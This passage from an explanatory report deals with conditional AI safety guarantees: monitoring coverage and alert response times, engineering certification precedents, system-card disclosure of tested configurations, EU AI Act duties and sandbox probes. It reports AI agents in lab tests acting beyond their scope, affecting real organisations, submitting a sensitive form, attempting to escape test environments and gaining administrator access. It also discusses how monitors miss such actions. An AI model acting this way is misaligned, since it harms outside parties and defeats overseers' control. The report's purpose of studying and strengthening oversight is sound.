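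The mistaken belief that the test was isolated probably made the evidence harder to recognise. A transcript of an attack on a real company can look much like one of an attack on an invented company, so a reviewer who believes the test has no internet connection will tend to read both as successful exercises. An independent record of network connections would have shown the difference without anyone interpreting the transcript.

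After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases again and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic hadn't missed many similar incidents, although the first scan would have excluded any transcript without the signs it looked for.

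### Tests and internal work with live internet access

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

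Giving an agent internet access makes it harder to monitor. In an isolated test, any connection to an outside address is a warning sign. When the agent is allowed online, a monitor has to judge what the agent does there, because a forbidden action can use the same type of connection as a permitted one.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

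Anthropic reported that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. An organisation that receives such a form may not know that an AI model sent it until Anthropic notices and tells it. A faster monitor would help Anthropic notice sooner, but how soon the organisation finds out also depends on who is responsible for telling it.

### Filling gaps in coverage

Where monitoring data is missing, operators need to add a monitor. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its more capable Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the machines that run its research, so it won't depend only on what models write. Some of its new checks regularly test whether the controls still work. A company that uses Cowork could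 similarly run a harmless test command in the virtual machine and see which of its security tools, if any, record it.

A monitor's coverage can also shrink when the model it oversees is replaced, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models are harder to oversee through their visible reasoning. A firm that tested a reasoning monitor on last year's model would therefore have to test it again on this year's.

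### Shortening the delay

For late data, the useful measure is the total time from an action to the response:

response time = time to deliver the record + time to review it + time to decide and stop the agent

A monitor can prevent harm only if the total delay is shorter than the time the agent needs to cause it. Faster delivery helps little if the alert then goes unread all weekend.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a reasoning monitor surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff meet both targets, a severe case could continue for about an hour after the monitor flags it. That would be much faster than in July, when OpenAI recognized the Hugging Face compromise nine days after it began. But an hour is still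 a long time for agents, which in July exchanged an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay in responding to actions the classifier recognises, but Anthropic still has a reason to keep logs and search them later for actions it misses.

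Blocking also ends legitimate work when the alarm is false. A false alarm is easier to accept in a test that engineers can restart than in a customer's half-finished task. A live monitor may therefore need a stricter setting in a laboratory than in a product, and results from one environment won't show how many harmful actions it would catch in the other.

### Reading the data and acting on it

Collecting more data can leave more records unread. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so a laboratory has to rely on filters and AI reviewers, which make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty with only about 1,300 transcripts, because each was extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

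Human reviewers also tire of approving actions one at a time. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users, and interrupted it more often. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking every step, which works only while they can follow what the agent is doing.

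Anthropic's auto mode gives some approval decisions to a classifier, which catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. A company that replaces human approval with such a classifier should know which actions it misses, because a few serious misses could matter more than many trivial ones.

Some people in AI policy think detection is now the main weakness. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. Anthropic's seven-month delay and the absence of reasoning monitors from OpenAI's tests support this. In the case of OpenAI's 27 June alert, however, the security tool detected the activity within about a day of the agents' gaining administrator access to the package service. Responders traced it to the right test, but the test continued anyway.

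The on-call staff had data, but they apparently didn't know what the internal team had seen in May, and OpenAI had no clear rule for when an agent's behaviour should stop a test, so better sensors would not have changed that decision. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts makes pausing the expected response unless staff can show that the alert is false. The rule will sometimes interrupt expensive research unnecessarily, but an engineer who can't tell what an agent is doing no longer has to prove that something is wrong before stopping it.

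## How do other engineering fields state guarantees that hold only under conditions?

Engineers who build rockets, medical machines and cars also reuse software and parts in settings where they haven't been tested. Two accidents show what can happen when nobody rechecks the assumptions. Several industries now have formal ways to record these assumptions and assign responsibility for checking them.

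### Ariane 5: an assumption about speed

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up just over 30 seconds after lift-off. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Nearly the same software was working well on Ariane 4.

One part of the program converted a number related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. If the number was too large, the unit's computer shut down. The guarantee was therefore conditional:

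If the speed-related number stays within the 16-bit limit, the unit keeps sending flight data.

Ariane 4's flight path kept the number within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast and exceeded it.

Engineers had looked for this type of failure and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

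The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it let crews restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but engineers kept it, presumably because they preferred not to change working software.

The rocket carried a backup unit, which ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once, so it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the other. But both units shared a design error, and the rule switched off two healthy computers. Failing closed is often right for a coding agent, but it is dangerous in a machine that can't safely stop. Lions recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates.

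### Therac-25: a missing interlock

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. The manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

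The Therac-20's software contained the same error that contributed to Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented injuries, so nobody recognised the problem until after the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner write, "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". The Therac-20's good record was evidence about its software and interlocks together, but little evidence about the software alone.

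AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After the accidents, a recall added hardware safeguards against software errors. But hardware is not always an independent check, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson observes 30 years later in *The Therac-25*.

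An AI product could hide a weakness in its model in the same way. If a strict output filter catches the harmful answers that the model fails to refuse, the product's record will look good. An integrator who uses the model without the filter can't rely on that record.

### Writing down the limits

The Lions inquiry into the Ariane 5 failure wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", a statement of how its design restricts its use. It concluded that such a statement would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. That is plausible, but someone would still have had to compare the statement with the trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the specification.

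Leveson and Turner describe a report that the US Air Force required its space contractors to give to operators. It listed the system's hazards, operating limits and past failures, and the contractor had to update it if a later change affected safety. Leveson and Turner thought the full Air Force programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments might require manufacturers to give users similar information.

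### FIPS 140-3: a certificate for a named platform

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data in a product. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for these modules, and the United States and Canada jointly run the programme that validates them. US agencies that need encryption must use a validated module, and data encrypted by any other module counts as unprotected under the programme.

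Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), an accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic module, and the certificate lists the version tested and its operational environment. For software, that environment is the operating system, hardware platform and processor. Laboratories can't use an emulator for the main operational tests because it might not behave exactly like the real module.

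The manual also sets out what has to happen when something changes.

| Change | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| A software module at the lowest security level moves, with its code unchanged, to a compatible operating system | The vendor or user may affirm that it still works |
| The vendor has to change the code to move the module | A laboratory reviews the new version, and the programme revalidates it |
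| A user modifies the module | The validation no longer applies |
| Two hardware versions differ only in the capacity of their hard drives | The vendor proves that both versions exist, with no further tests |
| Two hardware versions have different processors | The laboratory runs the full set of regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything |

The first row matters most to buyers. A vendor can describe its module as compliant on a platform that no laboratory has tested, but the programme "makes no statement" about whether the module works correctly there. The vendor must include a similar disclaimer in the module's security policy. Customers who want independent evidence must therefore compare their platform with the one on the certificate.

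The amount of new evidence the hardware rules require depends on the change. A larger disk needs almost none, while a new processor needs a lot. To write such rules, the programme has to know in advance which differences can affect security.

### Common Criteria: conditions the customer must meet

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which separates what the product must do from what its surroundings must provide, such as a locked server room or trustworthy administrators. The evaluators test the product and assume that the surroundings are as described, so the customer has to ensure that they are.

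The evaluated configuration can be very specific. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* gives the evaluated version of Windows 2000 as Service Pack 3 with one specified hotfix, running on x86 machines. The evaluation used a standard set of requirements intended for well-managed organisations whose users weren't hostile, so it gave limited assurance against determined attackers.

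### The Windows NT rating

Before Common Criteria, the US government rated operating systems under rules known as the Orange Book. A C2 rating meant a system could control which users opened which files and record what they did. Windows NT 3.5 received this rating in July 1995.

Windows NT's 1995 security rating covered stand-alone use on two Compaq models and one from Digital. It excluded networking, as critics have often said and as Microsoft (1998) confirms in a Windows NT security guide that the company later updated. Microsoft and the evaluators had agreed to finish evaluating the core of the system first, so that customers could benefit from the results sooner, and to add networking later. A networked version, NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a, passed in 1999.

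That second rating was also narrow. To match the evaluated configuration, customers could not substitute another model of computer, and they had to do without remote access, Microsoft's web server and the service that assigns network addresses automatically. Many offices would have needed at least one of these services.

Buyers sometimes treated the rating as unconditional. According to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), the Defense Information Systems Agency planned to install Windows NT on every system connected to a 6,500-node network. When asked about a known weakness, the agency's chief information officer pointed to the new C2 rating, which covered only stand-alone machines. The officer did not know the conclusions of a critical report that the agency had commissioned.

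Anyone who could reach the computer could start it from a floppy disk and read protected files without running Windows NT. A Microsoft manager said the evaluated machines had their floppy drives disabled. Security experts replied that real users rarely took such precautions. Several of these experts worked with companies that sold protection against the attack, but the agency's own contractor had reached a similar conclusion about the weakness.

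The government had a second step that could have caught such mismatches. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* distinguishes the evaluation of a product from the certification of one site, including its hardware, software and surroundings. An official who cited only the product's rating was relying on only the first step. Microsoft also published a checklist for reproducing the evaluated configuration of NT Server 4.0, but warned that following it did not make an installation C2-compliant (Microsoft, 2000).

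### Passing conditions to the next party

A chip maker often designs a part before it knows which car will contain it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The maker has to guess what the car will require and write down its assumptions of use. In an invented example, the maker of a brake-control chip assumes that a separate circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it freezes. The chip's safety argument then depends on a circuit that the chip maker doesn't supply.

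The carmaker then has to compare the assumption with its own design. If its circuit takes 50 milliseconds, it has to work out whether the delay could cause harm, because it can't rely on the chip's safety documents alone. It may then accept the difference, redesign part of the car or ask for a different chip.

An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, such as motorways in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. The vehicle can check these conditions during use, unlike those on a certificate. Under the levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE, a Level 3 system that is about to leave its domain prompts a person to take over, while a Level 4 system has to bring the vehicle to a safe state without help.

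This works only for conditions that the vehicle can detect. Heavy rain is easier to sense than black ice. If the sensors can miss a condition, the developer needs another safeguard, such as keeping the vehicles off the road when the forecast is bad.

Companies that sell online services often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the seller's controls in areas such as security and privacy. Some controls work only if the customer carries out certain duties. A payroll service, for example, can require a password, but it may depend on each customer to close the accounts of employees who leave. The report lists these duties as complementary user entity controls.

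The accountant does not test whether customers carry out these duties. A customer that files the report without reading the list may believe the accountant has checked the whole arrangement. The report can also leave out the service's own suppliers and list the controls the service expects from them. A chatbot company that uses another firm's model on a third firm's cloud could have such conditions at each step.

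| Device | Who writes the condition | Who must check it | What happens when the environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 tested environment | The vendor and laboratory | The organisation that uses the module | The vendor or user affirms that the module still works, or a laboratory retests it |
| Common Criteria environmental objectives | The vendor, often from a standard profile | The customer | The customer restores the conditions, accepts the risk or waits for a new evaluation |
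| ISO 26262 assumptions of use | The component maker | The firm that builds the component into a vehicle | The firm analyses the difference and, if necessary, changes the vehicle or component |
| Operational design domain | The developer of the driving system | The system, or the driver if the system only assists | The system hands over control or brings the vehicle to a safe state |
| SOC 2 user controls | The service company | The customer | The company revises the list in its next report, and customers adjust their controls |

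Only the operational design domain normally requires a response while the product is running. With the others, protection can weaken without anyone noticing if the responsible party never compares the actual conditions with the stated ones.

### Certificates that go out of date

Products often change before their evaluation is finished. A UK government *Certified Product List* gave an expected certification time of 6 to 12 months, and Microsoft's guide to Windows NT called it "almost impossible" to keep every version evaluated on time. The UK list also warned buyers that a different operating system, different hardware or extra networking could expose vulnerabilities that were absent from the evaluated configuration.

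Encryption software still has this problem. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that version 1.0.0 of a module for the programming language Go entered government review in December 2025 and was still under review in February, when work on validating version 1.26.0 had already begun. Slides from a testing laboratory (Lawlor, 2025) described an automated process meant to shorten reviews, but it was still a pilot.

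The delay is more serious for security fixes. A patch changes the code, so the certificate doesn't cover the patched version until the programme revalidates it. In the meantime, a customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. NIST offers a faster route for such fixes and can revoke the certificates of vendors that leave known vulnerabilities unfixed.

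Even when a certificate is up to date, a customer may be running something it doesn't cover. *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the security vendor Keyfactor, suggests asking whether the validated mode is on at runtime or only present in the installed software. In the example of the 1,000 laptops, the management console didn't show whether the mode was on.

### How well the comparison fits AI

An encryption algorithm should produce the specified output for a given key and input on every platform, and NIST's tests compare its results with known answers. If a module passes on one operating system, we have fairly good reason to expect the same results on a compatible one.

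A model's refusals have no such complete specification. Developers can only test a sample of prompts, and a small sample easily misses a rare change. Suppose a new serving setup flips one refusal in 600, about Kadadekar's corrected rate for batching. If flips are independent, the chance that a test of 300 prompts shows none is:

(599/600)³⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

A clean test result would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had changed. NIST has rules for which changes to disks and processors need retesting, but similar rules are hard to write for models. For compressed models, even knowing the number of bits isn't enough to tell whether two versions are equivalent.

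Serving stacks also change too quickly for traditional certification. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug could have appeared and disappeared during a six-month evaluation.

The comparison works much better for sandboxes. "No command writes outside this folder" is a specified behaviour, and a vendor can name the operating systems, packages and settings it depends on. A FIPS-style certificate for a sandbox would be useful, but vendors update coding agents so often that they would need a quick way to retest each version.

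The operational design domain is a closer match for the model itself. Automated vehicles also contain learned components that developers can test only on samples, and the domain restricts the vehicles to conditions in which those tests are informative. But a car has sensors for many of its conditions, whereas a firm that uses a hosted model usually can't see the model's numerical precision, batch size or chip. The provider can, so it would have to check those conditions itself or disclose them to the firms that build on its model.

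## How should labs and integrators document these conditions?

An integrator that builds on a hosted model has to learn many of the conditions on its safety guarantees from the lab that made it. The main public source is the system card, a document a lab publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. For each test, the integrator needs to know whether the lab ran it on the bare model or on something close to the product customers use.

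### What system cards say about the tested configuration

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) often answers this question directly.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Protections during the test |
|---|---|
| Difficult conversations drawn from real use | The model's own training only |
| Jailbreaks, using fixed prompts or attackers that adapt | The model's own training only |
| Standards for users under 18 | Under-18 protections on |
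| Automated search for jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity | The model together with its safeguards |

OpenAI has good reasons to test both the bare model and the whole system. The first test shows what happens if someone gets past the other safeguards, while the second shows more closely what an ordinary user encounters. An integrator who quotes a result from one kind of test as if it came from the other will misdescribe the product.

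A customer's protections also depend on how they access the model. A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. The monitor covers ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, an interface for developers. It doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, where according to OpenAI the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In the Responses API, the monitor still checks requests that have no lasting conversation identifier, but it can't connect them or pause the conversation automatically. A developer could therefore lose automatic pausing because of how they chose to send requests.

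A model's behavior can also depend on who the customer is. OpenAI gives vetted security teams a configuration called Daybreak Blue. On a test of writing code to prove that a software flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. A statement about how often Astra helps with such work means little unless it names the configuration.

Anthropic goes further and gives two configurations of one model different names. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the blogger paddo, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.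 When those safeguards trigger, they can pass the request to a fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback. An integrator that buys Fable therefore needs safety results for both Fable and the fallback, which it may not know it is using.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) states that Anthropic tested the model as an agent, in Claude Code and in controlling a computer, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Under those conditions, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The result may overstate the risk in Anthropic's own products. A firm that builds its own agent on Opus 5.5 would have to ask which of those safeguards it gets.

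An outside test of a later OpenAI model shows that results can depend on such details. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several named configurations on requests for help in evading the safety screening of DNA orders. With production safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the production configuration would have missed the problem. The problem matters in practice because, as SecureBio points out, jailbreaks can get past the classifiers and OpenAI can disable them for trusted customers.

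These statements describe safeguards more clearly than they describe the serving stack. A test run "without production safeguards" could have used 4-bit or 16-bit precision, on any chip. Customers can now see some serving choices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. Customers can't infer from the speed whether this mode affects refusals, so it would help to know whether the safety tests covered it.

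Labs can also misconfigure a test. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because the test had been misconfigured. The card's change log records the correction, so anyone who had used the old scores could find out that they had changed.

### Product documentation that admits limits

Documentation for coding agents tends to be more specific about environments. OpenAI's page on Codex permissions explains what happens when the operating system can't enforce a user's rules. On macOS, Codex refuses to run the command. On Linux and Windows, it refuses some policies that set different read and write rules for nested folders if the available sandbox can't apply them. Users can work out from this which failures will stop the agent.

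The page also warns that Codex's older sandbox settings can override its newer permission profiles. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains an older setting, Codex normally uses the older system and ignores the user's default profile. One leftover line could therefore leave a user running under different rules from those in their profile. For companies with a mixture of versions, OpenAI advises keeping an older restriction in place until every machine runs Codex 0.138.0 or later.

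Zed puts its most important limit near the top of its sandboxing page, in a note that Windows sandboxes are weaker under some conditions and may not stop every escape. The technical explanation comes much later, so a busy reader sees the warning even without reading that far.

### What EU law asks for

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system must give the firms that use it instructions covering, among other things:

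- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- the computing and hardware resources the system needs;
- maintenance, including software updates;
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance.

Article 11 and Annex IV require a longer technical file, which authorities can inspect. It must describe the intended hardware, the relevant software versions, the forms in which the provider sells the system, and how the system interacts with outside hardware and software. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

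These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Makers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII require labs to give integrators information about the model, including how it interacts with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, and the technical means needed to integrate it. Annex XI describes more detailed documentation for the authorities.

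Annex XII has no entry for numerical precision, batching or request routing. It requires software versions only "where applicable", and a lab that hosts its own model could reasonably answer that customers need no particular hardware. But Article 53 also requires the information to give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to let them meet their own duties. A lab that knew one of its serving modes weakened refusals would struggle to argue that this wasn't a limitation.

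Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants using a lab's hosted model. Once Article 13 applies, the firm's instructions must tell employers what could reduce the system's accuracy. If the lab moves the model to a more compressed format without telling the firm, those instructions may become wrong. Article 25(4) partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The firm could use that agreement to demand notice of such changes.

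Most coding agents and chatbots are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so Article 13 doesn't apply to them. The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the model, not the sandbox around it. The Act therefore usually wouldn't require a company in Zed's position to disclose its Windows limit.

### Testing models as people use them

Labs can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. According to the chapter, risk assessments should cover the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these can change how well protections work. Signatories should also match their evaluations to the expected context of use, for example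 by giving the model tools equivalent to those it will have in that context.

Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report describes the versions on offer and how their protections differ. It must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The lab has to update the report if those conditions occur or if the model's use or integration changes materially. These rules come close to requiring conditional guarantees in writing, but integrators don't automatically see the full report. Labs publish a summary where it is needed to manage the risks, and can leave out sensitive material.

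Under the Code's transparency chapter, integrators can directly ask a lab that has signed the Code for further information they need to understand the model or comply with the law, and the lab should normally answer within 14 days. An integrator could ask, for example, whether the lab tested refusals at the numerical precision it now uses to serve the model.

### How a safety case keeps track of assumptions

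Safety cases are useful here because they connect each assumption to the claims that depend on it. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such arguments, a main claim branches into smaller claims and ends in evidence. Assumptions have their own symbol, attached to the claims that need them. Part of an invented case for a chatbot might read:

1. The chatbot does not show users instructions for making a weapon.
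2. This holds because a filter checks every answer before the user sees it.
3. The evidence is a test in which the filter caught 995 of 1,000 dangerous answers.
4. The argument assumes that the customer has not switched the filter to asynchronous mode.

If a customer switches the mode, the test result is still correct, but claim 2 is now false and claim 1 is no longer supported. A reviewer can find the affected claims by following the links. In an ordinary report, the same assumption might appear in a footnote with no link to the conclusion.

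Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much of this structure. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, and treats harm from Anthropic's internal use separately from harm through external use. An appendix describes the monitoring and sandboxing of internal use, and their limitations. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so Anthropic has to defend an assumption that many safety arguments would take for granted.

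A written safety case still goes out of date. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose a partly automated way to revise one. They attach measurable indicators to parts of the argument, an idea from automated driving. When an indicator crosses its limit, the system flags the affected claims for someone to review. For the chatbot, one indicator could be the share of answers that the filter checked before release, with an alarm if it fell below 100%.

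The method can only track assumptions that somebody has written down and found a way to measure. "Every request reaches a server with the right settings" would have been a good assumption to track before Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, but such assumptions mostly become obvious after they fail. A safety case therefore needs new assumptions added after incidents, as well as updated measurements of the existing ones.

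### A worked record

A single protection doesn't need a full safety case. The table presents Zed's published statement about Windows as a short record. The format is an example, and the last two entries are invented because Zed's page doesn't list an owner or any changes that would trigger a new test.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A command run by Zed's agent can write only inside the open project, temporary storage and places the user has approved | Zed |
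| Mechanism | Bubblewrap, running inside WSL | Zed |
| Supported environments | Windows with WSL, a copy of bubblewrap that runs without administrator rights, and files on the Linux file system | Zed |
| Known weaker environments | Any writable location on the Windows drive, including the project itself | Zed |
| Behaviour on failure | Without WSL, commands run unsandboxed in the normal Windows shell. If bubblewrap can't create a sandbox, a command may run unsandboxed, with a warning in its output. If the project is on the Windows drive, the sandbox runs and Zed shows a warning | Zed |
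| Test evidence | Zed's developers could not escape through the Windows drive, and a standard renaming attack failed. They found no documented guarantee for all versions | Zed |
| Owner | Head of the sandbox team | Invented |
| Changes that require a new test | A new release of Windows, WSL or bubblewrap; a change to how WSL identifies Windows files; a change to Zed's path check | Invented |

A user can act on the record without knowing why Zed's sandbox is weaker on the Windows drive, since moving projects to the Linux file system avoids the problem.

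Filling in the fields shows where the public statement could be more precise. Zed describes its tests frankly but doesn't list the versions of Windows and WSL it tested, so a company can't check whether its laptops match. The word "may" in the failure entry also leaves unclear when a command runs without a sandbox. For a security manager, the most important case is probably a laptop without WSL, where the whole protection is missing. Zed's page mentions this in a paragraph mostly about which shell and file paths the command will use, so it is easy to overlook.

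An integrator or employer would add its own entries, such as how many of its Windows laptops have WSL, how many keep projects on the Windows drive, and who will move those projects. The vendor can't supply these facts, but without the vendor's list of weaker environments, the company wouldn't know to collect them.

### Objections to disclosure

Telling customers about a weak environment also tells attackers. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, partly because the full version contains information that attackers could use. That is a better reason to withhold details than to hide the condition itself. Integrators need to know in which environments a protection is absent or weaker, but they seldom need to know how to exploit the gap. OpenAI, for example, says which developer interface its misalignment monitor doesn't cover. Attackers are also more likely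 than ordinary customers to discover such gaps by trying.

Naming the environment sometimes reveals how to carry out the attack, especially if the vendor has found a flaw but not yet fixed it. In that case, the vendor can warn affected customers privately, fix the flaw and then publish, as software companies do with vulnerabilities.

A complete list of conditions could be too long for anyone to read. In Anthropic's August Risk Report, the discussion of a single threat model runs from page 17 to past page 80. But different readers need different amounts of detail. A user needs one sentence at the moment it matters, such as Zed's warning when a project is on the Windows drive. An integrator needs something like the record above, and an auditor may need the full file. If vendors publish machine-readable records, a company's management tools could check them against its machines, and nobody would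 have to read the entries that don't apply.

Rapid change makes documentation harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after 69 days. The software around the models changes even more often. A record of every build would be wrong within a week, and engineers would soon stop maintaining it. It is more practical to state the range of conditions in which a claim should hold and the changes that end it, such as a new precision, a new type of chip or a different filter mode. Astra's activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal signals, need a new test whenever the model changes, because OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model.

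Labs may also treat their infrastructure as a trade secret, because details of chips and batching can reveal costs. Article 53 of the AI Act allows for this by protecting confidential business information. Some of this secrecy is less valuable than it may seem, as Anthropic has already named the three families of chips it uses. Integrators can often manage with much less detail. A lab could tell them, "We ran our refusal tests at the precision that customers receive, and we will tell you before that changes," without disclosing its costs or hardware. Integrators would have to trust this promise, because they can't easily confirm it from outside.

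### Who should carry the duty?

One argument for making labs document these conditions is that only they, or the cloud companies that run their models, can see some parts of the serving stack. One lab can also serve thousands of integrators, so publishing a test once saves each of them from repeating it with less information. Small integrators might never run the test themselves.

Integrators know things the lab doesn't, because they choose the tools an agent can use, the operating systems they support and the people they sell to, and a lab can't foresee every combination. Some of the lab's protections also work only if the integrator uses them. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, so that it can act against one abusive user without blocking the whole application. It also lets enterprise customers set up alerts from the misalignment monitor.

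A sensible rule would be that whoever controls a condition records it and announces any changes. The lab would be responsible for the model and the serving stack, and the integrator for tools, settings and supported machines. The integrator would also be responsible for the claim it makes about the finished product, because only it knows how the parts fit together. The AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems similarly. Under Article 26, even the firm that uses the finished system has duties, including following the instructions and monitoring how the system works.

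Dividing the documentation between labs and integrators is harder when a cloud company sells the lab's model. The customer should get one document that covers both the lab's and the cloud company's conditions, or at least know which company to ask about each condition.

The gap is larger for open models, because the lab that releases the weights can't know who will compress them, and the person who publishes a 4-bit copy may have no safety team. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Ordinary compression uses a tiny fraction of that. The lab could publish refusal results for the most common compressed formats, and sites that host the copies could ask uploaders to state the compression method and whether anyone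 has tested refusals since. An integrator who finds neither should assume that the original model's safety results don't cover the copy, and test it.

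## How can the conditions be tested and audited?

A record of conditions is useful only if someone checks it on the machines where people use the product. Some checks take seconds on one laptop, while others need thousands of prompts or access to a lab's servers.

### A harmless action that the sandbox should block

Anthropic describes a quick way to confirm that Claude Code's sandbox is working. The user asks Claude to run a few harmless commands, one of which tries to create an empty file called sandbox-probe in the home folder. Under the default settings, the sandbox should block that command. If the file appears and the user hasn't allowed commands to write there, something is wrong. In that case, the user deletes the file and opens the sandbox panel, which shows whether the sandbox is on and whether any package is missing.

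The probe is more informative than a list of installed packages. Claude Code checks for the packages at startup, but recent versions of Ubuntu can stop bubblewrap from building a sandbox even when all of them are installed.

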